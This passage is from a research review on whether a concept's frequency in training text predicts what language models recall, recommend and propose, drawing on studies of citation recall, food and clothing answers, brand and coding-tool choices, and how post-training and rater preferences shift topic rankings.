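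Other research on scholarly references supports the link. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) found that a model reproduced references almost word for word once a paper had more than about 1,000 citations. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked three models who wrote each of 9,108 papers. For papers with at most two citations, more than 98% of the names were wrong or missing. For the most cited papers, the figure was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

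Zhong and colleagues also checked their proxy, citation count, against two open corpora and found that highly cited papers tended to appear in them more often. After they controlled for field, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about 35%, so the odds of a correct answer grew roughly as the number of citations to the power 0.6. This exponent resembles a frequency elasticity, but it applies to recalling an answer on request, not to proposing an idea.

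### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues based their formula on superposition, the idea that a neural network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept can be pictured as an arrow in a space with *N* dimensions. Up to *N* arrows can all be at right angles to one another, and then looking up one concept picks up nothing from the others. With more than *N* arrows, some must overlap, and looking up a concept returns its own signal plus a little of every concept it overlaps with. Two arrows pointing in random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so a network with 100 times as many dimensions has a tenth of the overlap.

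On this account, a model recalls a concept when the concept's signal is stronger than the interference. Repetition in the corpus strengthens the signal, and extra parameters reduce the interference by providing more dimensions. If both effects follow power laws, the logarithm of the signal-to-interference ratio is the sum of a term in log frequency and a term in log parameter count. The sigmoid converts this sum into a score. The researchers chose the sigmoid because it is convenient and stays between 0 and 1, and they say that their data are consistent with this account but do not rule out others.

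They did not look inside any of the models, but Zhong and colleagues did so with two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Zhong's group could predict the log of a paper's citation count from a model's internal state just before it began to answer. The R² was about 0.6, meaning that the predictions explained about 60% of the variation, compared with 0.13 for predictions from the title alone. When the group suppressed the part of the internal state that carried this information, the model made more mistakes on papers it otherwise got right. Something related to frequency therefore seems to play a part in recall, though it is not necessarily the strength of a signal relative to interference.

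Limited memory could cause similar failures without any interference. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) treats a model as a store with a fixed number of bits. Recording which of ten equally likely answers is correct takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can hold 48 such answers perfectly. If the same 160 bits have to cover 96 answers evenly, the paper's formula implies that at least 26% will be wrong, even though the model has seen every one. The theory treats all facts as equally common, so it would need a further assumption to explain the effect of frequency, such as that training gives more bits to common facts. The interference and limited-memory accounts both predict that larger models will recall rarer facts, so recall scores alone cannot show which is right.

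### How much text is worth a larger model?

The fitted slopes let us estimate roughly how much more text on a topic would improve quality as much as a larger model does. Simple slopes are reasonable in the middle of the sigmoid's range, where it is almost straight. Among the Llama models that Smith and colleagues tested, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22. Across all the dense models, ten times as many works on a topic raised it by about 0.08. To match a model ten times larger, a topic would need 0.224 / 0.080 = 2.8 tenfold increases in works, or about 630 times as many. A topic with 30 works would need about 19,000.

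The two slopes come from different fits, one to the Llama family and the other to all four families. The formula estimates both effects together and gives 1.48 / 0.46 = 3.2 tenfold increases, or about 1,650 times as many works. The number of works is also only a proxy for the amount of training text. If ten times as many works bring only five times as much text, 630 times as many works correspond to about 90 times as much text.

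A more serious problem is that these slopes come from comparing different topics, not from varying how much was written about one topic. The task also favours broad topics, because a model can choose any ten of the hundreds of thousands of works on economics, while only 32 works exist on school dropout in rural areas. Some of the apparent benefit of frequency may therefore come from having more right answers.

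Even if the exchange rate is wrong by a factor of ten, a few extra essays would improve recall of an obscure idea much less than the next generation of larger models would. But scale has limits too. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and the largest model they tested has 1.6 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues had projected that the BLOOM models would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on questions about rare facts.

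### Facts that a model stores but cannot reach

These projections may be too pessimistic, because models have often stored the rare facts they fail to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

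GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rarity, measured by page views, affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most viewed fifth. It could recall 63% of the stored facts from the least viewed pages and 85% of those from the most viewed. The surrounding article may have helped the models guess, so the storage figures could be somewhat too high.

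Zhong and colleagues found a similar gap for papers with at most two citations. GPT-4o could name almost none of their authors, but when asked to pick the right team from four, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. Its score fell when the wrong answers included real collaborators of the first author, but stayed far above chance. Some of its success may therefore have come from information about who works in which area, rather than memory of the particular paper.

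Models recall more when they can reason before answering. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 21.4 points to 12.5. This gives the reasoning view some support even for arbitrary facts, where reasoning should help least. But the test questions already pointed to the missing fact, while a request for three safety projects does not point to shutdown drills.

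Putting the fact in the prompt removes most of the effect of frequency. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy was highest on the rarest facts. *MemoReason* (2026) tested a version of Olmo 3 with questions about 100 documents, first with the real names and then with invented ones. If familiarity with the names helped, accuracy should have fallen most where the real names were common in the training data. The correlation was −0.10, and its confidence interval included zero. These results fit the context view's prediction that frequency matters little once a document supplies the fact. However, someone still has to find the document, and a model that can't recall an idea may not produce the right search terms.

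### From recalling an idea to proposing it

To propose a known idea unaided, a model must either recall it or work it out afresh. A model that had never read about shutdown drills might still invent them by thinking about fire drills. The studies of birthplaces and authors can't show how often this happens, because they test facts that can't be deduced, such as where Dante was born.

Ideas should also be easier to recall than references. A model that gets a paper's authors, year and journal wrong can still describe the shutdown drill in it well enough to propose one, so a model probably needs much less text to learn an idea than Smith and colleagues' formula suggests. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested recall of research ideas.

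Their experiment comes closer to planning than the others because it let the models choose which references to list, but this also means it measures more than recall. When Llama 3.1 8B lists heavily cited papers, it may be unable to produce obscure ones, or it may be able to produce some of them but list the heavily cited ones first. The researchers acknowledge that they scored only the references each model chose to give.

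Models often leave out options they know, so good recall does not show that a model will propose an idea. Poor recall is most likely to matter when the idea appears in very little text and the model is small and has no search tool. It is unlikely to stop a leading model with web access from proposing a widely discussed agenda.

To settle whether recall explains any link between frequency and proposals, researchers would need to measure recall and proposals for the same ideas. They could take several hundred published safety projects, count the documents about each in an open corpus such as Olmo 3's, and ask the model trained on it to explain each project by name. They could then ask the model many times for projects worth doing, without naming any. If frequency stopped predicting the proposals among projects that the model explained equally well, recall would be the bottleneck, and larger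 models and better search should remove most of it. If the common projects still came up more often, the cause would have to be how the model chooses among ideas it already knows.

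## Does frequency predict which option a model names or picks?

When someone asks for three ideas, a model that can recall twenty safety projects has to choose which ones to name. Researchers have studied this kind of open choice mostly with food and clothing, consumer brands, and programming tools, which are easier to find in text than research projects. Most of the experiments test salience, meaning which options the model names when the request lists none, but a few test preference by showing the model every option first.

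### Food and clothing in 110 cultures

Li and colleagues had the base model OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour would probably eat or wear. It named 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different items of clothing. They then searched Dolma, the model's pretraining corpus, to work out where each answer came from.

Their method searches for documents from which the model could have learned to associate an item with a culture. A document qualifies if it mentions both within 2,048 tokens, the longest passage the model processed at once in training, and mentions that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. A document that mentions the other cultures up to twice as often as that one still qualifies if the item and the culture appear within two sentences of each other.

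The researchers divided the number of qualifying documents by the number of all documents that mention the item. They called an item memorised for a culture if this share was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average across the cultures for which the model had named the item. Biryani meets this threshold for India, but roast turkey doesn't meet it for any culture.

An item counted as common if the model named it for at least half of the 110 cultures, as it did with chicken and jeans. Sometimes the model named an item it had memorised for another culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. It also produced vaguer versions of memorised items, such as "robe" for kimono, and variations on common ones, such as "blue shirt".

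| Type of answer | Share of different foods | Share of food answers | Share of different clothes | Share of clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised for the culture | 46% | 4% | 26% | 0.8% |
| Common to most cultures | 4% | 79% | 11% | 91% |
| Borrowed from another culture | counted as memorised | 11% | counted as memorised | 4% |
| Vaguer version of a memorised item | 31% | 5% | 32% | 3% |
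| Variation on a common item | 8% | 0.1% | 33% | 0.2% |

The model had learned more than a thousand distinctive foods but seldom named them. The share varied widely between cultures, with memorised foods making up 42% of the answers about Mexican neighbours and none of those about Trinidadian ones. Cultures that appear in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model also named more of these cultures' items in answers about other cultures.

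Common items with higher corpus counts also came up for more cultures, with rank correlations of 0.52 for food and 0.55 for clothing.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the frequency elasticity for clothing, which Li and colleagues did not attempt. The 110 common items made up 91% of the answers, averaging about 0.83% each. The 258 memorised items made up less than 5%, even counting answers in which the model named them for the wrong culture, and averaged about 0.018% each. A common item therefore came up about 45 times as often as a memorised one. Almost all the common items were at least 1,000 times as frequent in the corpus as the memorised items, by the paper's average. If 1,000 is the typical ratio, the elasticity is log 45 / log 1,000, or about 0.55, which would be compression.

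The estimate could easily be too high or too low. It may be too high because the common group is defined as items the model named often, and because a kimono suits few of the 110 neighbours. It may be too low because the paper averages ratios, so a few very rare garments can make the average much larger than the typical ratio.

A model may also name chicken or jeans because they are likely to be right, not just because they are common in its training data. The prompt asked what a neighbour would *probably* eat or wear, and both are good guesses almost anywhere. The two explanations are hard to separate, since people may write about jeans often because so many people wear them.

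### Brands that models recommend

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to recommend up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. They switched off web search and asked each model 40 times per category, which produced 1,200 lists.

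Many well-known brands never appeared in the lists, including Craftsman and Black+Decker for drills, L.L.Bean for jackets, and Braun for coffee makers. The researchers compared the lists with the market research company Kantar's measure of brand popularity and found little systematic relationship. The two most popular cruise lines, Carnival and Royal Caribbean, ranked high, but Viking, with a popularity score of 70, also ranked high, while Disney, with 111, rarely appeared. For drills and jackets, the models favoured premium brands such as DeWalt and Patagonia.

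They then looked for other measures that might predict a brand's prominence. They gave a brand 1 for coming first in a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if it was absent, then averaged these scores over all the lists. For 82 brands, they regressed the log odds of the average score on the logs of five measures of visibility, adjusting for product category.

| Measure | Coefficient | Standard error |
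|---|---|---|
| Google search interest | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| News mentions | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Online conversation | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Wikipedia page views | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| Advertising spending | −0.14 | 0.10 |

Only the coefficients for search and news differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Search ranked first in every version of the analysis, but second place depended on the method. In a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients to make them more stable when the measures overlap, online conversation ranked second and news was close to zero. The five measures are too closely related to separate reliably with only 82 brands. The equation resembles the elasticity formula, but the search coefficient of 1.06 is not a frequency elasticity, because it describes searches rather than text and the score combines how often a brand appears with how high it ranks.

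These results don't clearly count against the repetition view, because a brand's popularity among shoppers can differ greatly from its frequency in a corpus. Market share measures sales, and people buy many products, such as cat food, without writing about them. A professional drill may sell fewer units and still attract hundreds of reviews and forum threads. The measure of online conversation counts brand mentions in online text, so it is much closer to corpus frequency. The models' tendency to favor premium brands might therefore reflect how much enthusiasts write about them, but it might also reflect the brands' quality or an assumption that people who ask for advice want something good.

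Wikipedia page views may be a poor proxy for the frequency of established brands, so their small negative coefficient is weak evidence about whether frequency predicts a model's choices. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in Olmo 3's 7.4-trillion-token training data. The counts had an average rank correlation of 0.76 with page views across a sample that mixed very common entities with very rare ones. Among the common entities alone, the correlation was only 0.34 for products and 0.28 for organisations.

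Malthouse and colleagues also tested whether the missing brands would appear when a shopper described a need. In one request, a teacher who takes students on field trips wanted a waterproof jacket that was tough, affordable and practical. Across 20 such requests for each product, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. The researchers then wrote requests using language from the brands' own marketing, and Craftsman's figure rose to 81% and L.L.Bean's to 89%.

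The models therefore knew both brands well enough to recommend them. L.L.Bean's rise from 5% to 89% multiplied its odds of being listed by about 135. With an elasticity of 0.5, the brand would need roughly 18,000 times as much text for frequency alone to produce the same increase. This supports the context view. However, the researchers chose the two brands because the models had left them out, and few shoppers would phrase a request like an advertisement.

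### Concentrated answers to single questions

*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) used a larger set of questions and shows that the apparent effect of a brand's size depends on what researchers average. Żatuchin followed 50 brands in business software, consulting, financial technology, online shopping and health technology. In February 2026 he asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro 250 questions, five times each, and he repeated this in September. Only Perplexity searched the web, which it did for every answer. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, a company in this business. He states that the results identify no causal mechanism.

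He measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. For ten brands, it ranges from 0, when all of them come up equally often, to 0.90, when only one comes up. The average across the five industries was 0.30 in both February and September. Revenue was more concentrated than recommendations in every industry. For business software, the Gini coefficient was 0.81 for revenue and 0.19 for recommendations, and HubSpot came up more often than Salesforce even though it had less than a tenth of Salesforce's revenue. Larger brands still tended to come up more often, with a rank correlation of 0.64 in February and 0.62 in September.

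This would look like strong compression if revenue were a good proxy for corpus frequency, but an answer can name several brands, so a popular brand doesn't have to displace a less popular one. Averaging over 50 questions per industry also hides how repetitive the answers to each question were. For 204 of the 250 questions, at least one of the ten brands appeared in 80% or more of the answers.

Answers to narrow questions often named specialist companies. Doxy.me, which was not among the 50 brands, appeared in every answer about telehealth for a medical practice, and Follow Up Boss appeared in every answer about customer-tracking software for estate agents. These companies are presumably much rarer in training text than Salesforce or Philips, but they fit the questions better. A safety project that little has been written about might also come up reliably when someone describes the exact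 problem it addresses, but almost never when someone asks for "projects that make AI safer".

Żatuchin suggests that corpus frequency concentrates recommendations on a few brands, while post-training for helpful, balanced answers spreads them across more brands. He measured neither influence. Search made some difference, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini agreed on the most-named brand for 74% of questions in February, while each agreed with Perplexity, which searches the web, on about 64%.

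### Choosing when every option is in view

When a prompt lists all the options, the model doesn't have to generate them, so any remaining effect of frequency must come from preference. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) put one real brand, such as the skincare brand CeraVe, in a list with nine invented ones. All ten products had the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. Three models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

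This is a very strong preference for a familiar name, but it doesn't show how the preference changes with frequency. The invented brands were absent from the corpus, so a brand with 10,000 mentions might still have no advantage over one with 1,000. A careful shopper might also avoid nine unknown brands, even if their listings look identical.

Mozafari and colleagues tested finer differences in frequency by asking two Olmo models which of two entities was more popular. The resulting rankings correlated with corpus counts at an average of 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter one. When all the entities were common, the correlations fell to 0.45 and 0.51. Frequency is good evidence of popularity, so the models may simply have been answering the question well. The results suggest models have learned roughly how common things are, but don't show that the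 models use this knowledge when choosing what to buy or build.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closest to a causal test in *BiasBusters*. They gave seven models a choice among five online services that could all do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. They tested ten kinds of service, with 100 requests for each, and rotated the order of the options. On average, between 25% and 37% of a model's picks would have had to go to a different service for all five to get equal shares.

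The strongest identified influence on a model's choice of service was how closely the service's description matched the request. The order of the options also mattered, especially when no service was a clear favourite. After continued pretraining on about 3.5 million tokens of text about a single service, roughly thirty books' worth, Qwen3-8B was more biased towards that service.

Extra text can therefore change a model's preference even when the model sees all the alternatives. But this text was concentrated at the end of training, and the same amount scattered through trillions of tokens might have much less effect. The experiment also promoted only one service, so it cannot show how the effect grows with frequency.

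### Programming languages that models recommend and use

Software projects let researchers compare what a model recommends with what it does. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, mostly from 2024, to write the initial code for five projects. They chose projects that Python suits poorly because it runs relatively slowly, such as a trading platform that has to react very fast. Each model attempted each project 100 times.

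Python was the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, or 58%. No model used Rust, a fast language that suits several of the projects. When the same models were asked to rank the best languages for each project, their top recommendation differed from the language they had used most in 33 of the 40 cases, or 83%. They seldom ranked Python highly and sometimes left it off the list.

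One explanation is that a request for a ranking makes the model compare languages, while a request for code lets it start writing in whichever language comes up first. The elasticity could then be low for what a model recommends and high for what it does. An automated alignment researcher might similarly give a balanced account of which experiments matter most and then run the most familiar one.

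The models might also choose Python over Rust because they have seen more Python and so write it better. Python would then be a reasonable choice for the model even if an expert programmer would choose differently. Frequency would still have influenced the decision, but by affecting how well the model can carry out the plan. The same could apply to research if a model can write working code for a common type of experiment but struggles with a rare one.

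Twist and colleagues also gave the models 525 smaller Python tasks and recorded which libraries (packages of ready-made code) they used. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries in total. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. The models used pandas, a data-analysis library from 2010, for 58% of the tasks and never used Polars, a similar library from 2020, even though interest in Polars was growing twice as fast on the code-sharing site GitHub.

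People have had more time to write about older libraries, so these results fit the repetition view, but they also fit a preference for software with a long record of working. Telling a model to avoid popular options may not be enough to change the pattern. Di Sipio, Di Rocco and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs*, gave Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that instruction and still found a bias towards popular Java libraries.

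Twist and colleagues did not count how often each programming language appears in any training corpus. They point out that Python only took the lead on GitHub in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub code should have produced more varied choices. They suspect that model developers selected Python-heavy training data or encouraged Python in post-training. In the first case, an elasticity of 1 might explain the results, while in the second the models would favour Python by more than its frequency implies.

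### Tools that coding agents install

When a coding agent chooses a tool, it also installs the tool and writes the code that uses it. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in February 2026, such as "i need a database, what should i use". They ran three Claude models on four small projects and could identify a main choice in 2,073 responses.

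The agent chose GitHub Actions in 94% of the responses about automated testing and release, and Stripe in 91% of those about payments. It never chose Redux, a long-established tool for managing data in a web app, although it mentioned Redux 23 times. In 12% of the responses it used no outside product and wrote the feature itself.

Ong and Vikati say they cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in training data. Their company, Amplifying, sells this kind of analysis to software vendors, and they used Claude Code itself to identify the choices.

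Redux is a difficult case for a simple version of the repetition view, since programmers have written about it for many years. But in some of that writing, they complain about it or recommend something simpler. Corpus counts normally treat a warning and a recommendation as one mention each, though the two might have opposite effects on what a model picks. Counts of a safety agenda that many people had criticised would have the same problem.

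A follow-up report, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, repeated the tests with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agent wrote its own code in 21% of choices with both models, compared with 11–14% with the older models. For caching (storing data for quick reuse), Redis fell from 42% of choices in the original tests to 21% with Fable. The amount of text about Redis probably didn't shrink between the tests, so some other change in the models must explain the fall.

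Fable wrote 16 caches itself, and each came with a note naming Redis as the eventual replacement. It mentioned the email service SendGrid in 55% of its answers about email but never chose it. These results fit the idea that frequency makes a model more likely to list an option, while something else determines which one it picks.

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 have training data that ends in the same month, and they chose the same tool for 80% of the requests. Amplifying takes their different choices on the other 20% as evidence that training data does not determine these preferences. That is plausible, but the two models' pretraining data may have differed despite the shared cutoff date.

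Agents from different companies disagree more. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick for Your Stack* summarises 16,893 sessions run by the marketing firm Armature, in which Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor all picked the same tool only 42% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from web search, which Codex used in 94% of its sessions and Claude Code in about 30%. A developer's commercial interests might also matter. Codex chose OpenAI's own service for voice assistants, and *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) investigates whether models generally favour their developers' products.

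Agents have less room to choose when they work on an existing project. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes that agents submitted to software projects. The agents used a wide variety of libraries, but only 1.3% of the changes added a new one to the project. The variety probably came mostly from the people who set up the projects. Frequency should therefore have the most influence at the start of a project, when little has been decided.

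However, agents can stop following instructions during long tasks. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents do research on their own. The agents repeatedly used popular libraries and datasets when their instructions specified others. Even after the researchers supplied documentation for the right library, an agent that hit an error would often blame the library and return to a version it knew from training. The researchers attribute this to training data but did not count how often each library appeared in it.

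### What the choices imply about the elasticity

Few of these studies counted how often the options appear in a corpus. Li and colleagues compared what a model named with counts from its own pretraining data, and Mozafari and colleagues made the same comparison for judgements of popularity. Tan and colleagues counted the names of shopping items in a proxy corpus, but they related the counts to how accurately models predicted shoppers' preferences. The table shows what each kind of choice suggests about the elasticity.

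| Choice | Measure of frequency | What it suggests about the elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Food and clothing (Li and colleagues) | Counts in the model's own corpus | Positive in a base model, and perhaps around 0.5 for clothing |
| Brands (Malthouse and colleagues) | Searches, news and online mentions | Positive if these measures follow corpus frequency, but the wording of a request can matter much more |
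| Brands (Żatuchin) | Revenue | Positive on average, with no usable value because answers can name several brands |
| Interchangeable services (Blankenstein and colleagues) | Text added about one service | Positive for preference after a concentrated dose late in training |
| Programming languages (Twist and colleagues) | None | Possibly higher when models write code than when they give advice |
| Coding tools (Ong and Vikati; Amplifying) | None | Unknown, but other influences can keep well-known tools from being chosen |

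The evidence that models favor options that appear more often in pretraining data is strongest for what base models name unprompted. The brand studies of finished assistants are consistent with this effect but do not measure it. Newer coding agents can mention a familiar option often and still pick another.

A better test could use Olmo 3 and its intermediate versions. Researchers could count mentions of several hundred products or software libraries in the training corpus, separating recommendations from complaints, and ask each version for suggestions hundreds of times. They could then estimate the elasticity while controlling for quality, using outside measures such as laboratory tests of drills or speed tests of libraries.

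To test whether frequency causes a model to favor an option, researchers could invent ten equally good products and train a model on a different number of documents about each, from ten to 10,000. They could then ask the model to recommend a product, first without naming any and then with all ten listed. If the model favored the products it had seen more often only when it had to come up with the options itself, frequency would be acting through salience, and a complete list would remove most of the effect. If it also favored them when all ten were listed, a longer list would not be enough to remove the effect.

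## Does post-training keep or overturn the corpus's ranking?

The best evidence that models name ideas that are frequent in their pretraining data comes from base models, but most people ask post-trained assistants for plans. Post-training could preserve the base model's ranking of ideas, exaggerate it or replace it.

### Climate solutions before and after post-training

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, compared what base and post-trained models propose for dealing with climate change. They wrote 64 versions of one request, such as a request for the most promising concrete pathway to resolve the climate crisis, by combining four adjectives, four nouns and four goals. They put each version to 29 models 50 times, which produced 92,800 short answers. Twenty-four of the models came from eight families, including Llama, Qwen and OLMo, with a base model, a post-trained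 model of similar size and a larger post-trained model from each. The other five were ClimateGPT, which was trained for climate questions, and four newer general models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

A language model picked out the key terms in each answer. The researchers grouped 12,000 of these terms into 48 topics by hand, with help from clustering software, and a classifier sorted the rest. In a manual check, just under 90% of the classifier's labels were right. For each topic, they then modelled how many of the 50 answers mentioned it:

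log odds of a mention = baseline + effect of post-training + effect of model family + effect of the prompt's wording

This is a mixed-effects binomial model. The last two terms separate the effect of post-training from differences between model families and between wordings. The post-training effect takes one value for models of similar size and another for the larger models.

Renewable energy rose by a log odds ratio of 3.8 in the large post-trained models, while nuclear energy fell by about 2.0. Alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches, such as collective action, also became less common after post-training.

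A log odds ratio of 3.8 multiplies the odds by e^3.8, or 44.7. Peter and colleagues say this makes renewable energy almost 50 times more likely to appear, but that confuses odds with probability. For example, a topic that appears in 10% of answers has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 44.7 gives about 5 to 1, or 83% of answers, which is roughly eight times as many as before.

A repeat of the experiment asked the eight base models and the large post-trained ones about poverty and homelessness. The average distance in meaning between the key terms in a model's answers fell from 0.71 to 0.59, where 0 means identical terms. The table shows the largest shifts from both experiments as shares of answers, using two invented starting points.

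| Topic | Log odds ratio | Odds multiplied by | Share after, from 10% | Share after, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 3.8 | 44.7 | 83% | 98% |
| Universal basic income | 3.3 | 27 | 75% | 96% |
| Reskilling | 2.4 | 11 | 55% | 92% |
| Nuclear energy | about −2.0 | 0.14 | 1.5% | 12% |
| Landlord reform | −3.1 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 4% |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 4% |

Some of these shifts may have causes other than post-training. The base models continued a sentence that began "If I had to describe", while the post-trained models received an instruction. Base models also go off topic more often, so any popular solution could become more common after post-training just because more responses answer the question. The large models differ from the base models in size as well as training. Some models also took "concrete" to mean the building material, including the post-trained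 OLMo 3, which recommended surviving climate change in a reinforced concrete structure.

### Why a shift in odds doesn't reveal the ranking

The published effects are consistent with post-training either amplifying or reversing the base models' ranking of topics. We need to know where each topic started to tell which happened. For example, the odds of renewable energy rose by a factor of about 330 (e^5.8) relative to nuclear energy. That shift exaggerated renewable energy's lead if it was already ahead in the base models, but almost certainly reversed the order if nuclear energy was ahead.

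Plotting each topic's log odds after post-training against its log odds in the base models would help separate amplification from other changes. Pure amplification would put the topics on a line with a slope above 1, so common topics would gain and rare ones would lose. Topics far from the line would have moved for reasons unrelated to how common they were. Peter and colleagues released their data and code, so drawing this plot would require no new model answers.

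They interpret the climate results as a preference for technical fixes over political change, which other researchers had already found in writing about climate. That preference doesn't explain why nuclear power, a technical fix, fell. Developers steering their models away from controversy might explain that drop, but not why universal basic income, which is also controversial, rose. Amplification of ideas that were already common could account for some of the results.

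The results for nuclear energy are also the best hint that developers can change the ranking. The four newer general models mentioned nuclear energy much more often than the older post-trained models, and promoted carbon pricing more. That fits the prediction that different post-training methods produce different rankings. But the newer models may also have been trained on different text, and the researchers had no base versions of them for comparison.

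The study's main limitation is that it uses base models as a proxy for the corpus, without counting how often renewable energy, nuclear power or landlord reform appears in the training text. Peter and colleagues chose base models because they allow a controlled comparison, whereas a sample of real text would introduce its own biases. But a base model may already compress or exaggerate the proportions in its corpus, as OLMo-7B appeared to do with clothing. The study therefore measures the effect of post-training on a base model's proposals, and applying its results to the corpus's ranking requires assuming that the base model reflects that ranking.

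### Raters prefer familiar text

Post-training could amplify common ideas if the people who compare answers prefer familiar text. Zhang and colleagues measured this preference with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers to a question had the same correctness rating. They measured familiarity by the average log probability that a base model gave each word or part of a word.

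People tended to rate the more familiar answer as more helpful. An increase in relative familiarity from one standard deviation below average to one above made an answer 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be preferred. In four other preference datasets, one of them rated by GPT-4 instead of people, the preferred answer was the more familiar one 54 to 62% of the time.

A short derivation shows how this preference would change a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raises the reward that answers receive, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose the reward is an answer's real usefulness plus α times its log probability under the base model. The best possible model then gives each answer a probability proportional to:

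(base model's probability)^γ × e^(usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Because α is positive, γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2 and the base model proposes one of two equally useful projects three times as often as the other, the post-trained model proposes it nine times as often. A γ of 2 also doubles *a* in the elasticity formula.

Among equally useful answers, then, familiarity can widen the gaps in the base model's ranking but can't reverse it. A rarer answer can overtake a common one only if raters think it is more useful. The formula implies that its advantage in usefulness must exceed (α + β) times the natural log of the ratio between the common answer's probability and its own in the base model. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.1, and the base model favours interpretability over shutdown drills by 10 to 1. The drills need an advantage of more than 0.6 × 2.3, or about 1.4 units of reward. In the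 standard model of rater choice, an advantage of 1.4 means raters would prefer the drills by about 4 to 1 if both answers were equally familiar.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the HelpSteer result concerns wording, not ideas. A base model might assign a higher probability to an obscure proposal in ordinary prose than to a famous one in strange prose. So the measurements show that raters favour familiar text, and we can only infer that they favour frequent ideas.

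### Asking for a list recovers some of the variety

Zhang and colleagues also compared models' answers with how often each US state is named in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. When they asked for one state at a time, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. They then asked for every possible answer with its probability, and Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities were close to each state's share of mentions in RedPajama, with a divergence of 0.12, where 0 is a perfect match.

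This suggests that a finished model can still roughly reproduce the corpus's proportions, even when its single answers favor the top-ranked items more than the corpus does. The evidence is only suggestive because RedPajama is a proxy for Claude's training data. People also write more about populous states, so Claude could have reached similar numbers from what it knows about population.

In Verbalized Sampling, the researchers ask a model for several answers with their probabilities. They tested it on 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, taking 100 responses per question. On average, direct requests produced 10% of the possible answers, the basic version of the method produced 67%, and a plain request for a list produced 64%, so the probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the method did about as well as a request for all the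 answers, or slightly worse.

Someone planning safety research should therefore see more of the rarer projects by asking once for twenty than by asking twenty times for one. Asking for a list may not bring up every neglected idea, though. Peter and colleagues had the four newer models list 15 climate ideas, revise them to be as different as possible, and then give a final one-sentence answer. The final answers relied somewhat less on renewable energy but still rarely included alternative economic systems.

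### Models settle on a topic before they start writing

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that a post-trained model often commits to a topic before it produces its first word. They gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. For all eight prompts, the post-trained model named fewer topics than the base model, and its most common topic made up a larger share of its answers.

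The researchers then looked for the plan inside the model. They let it answer an open prompt, then asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Normally, it correctly said no. But they could get it to say yes by replacing its internal record of the prompt with one from a request about a specific topic, such as haggis. This worked for all eight topics, at least when they made the swap at the right moment. The model seems to store its intended topic while reading the prompt, and to check its answer against that intention when asked.

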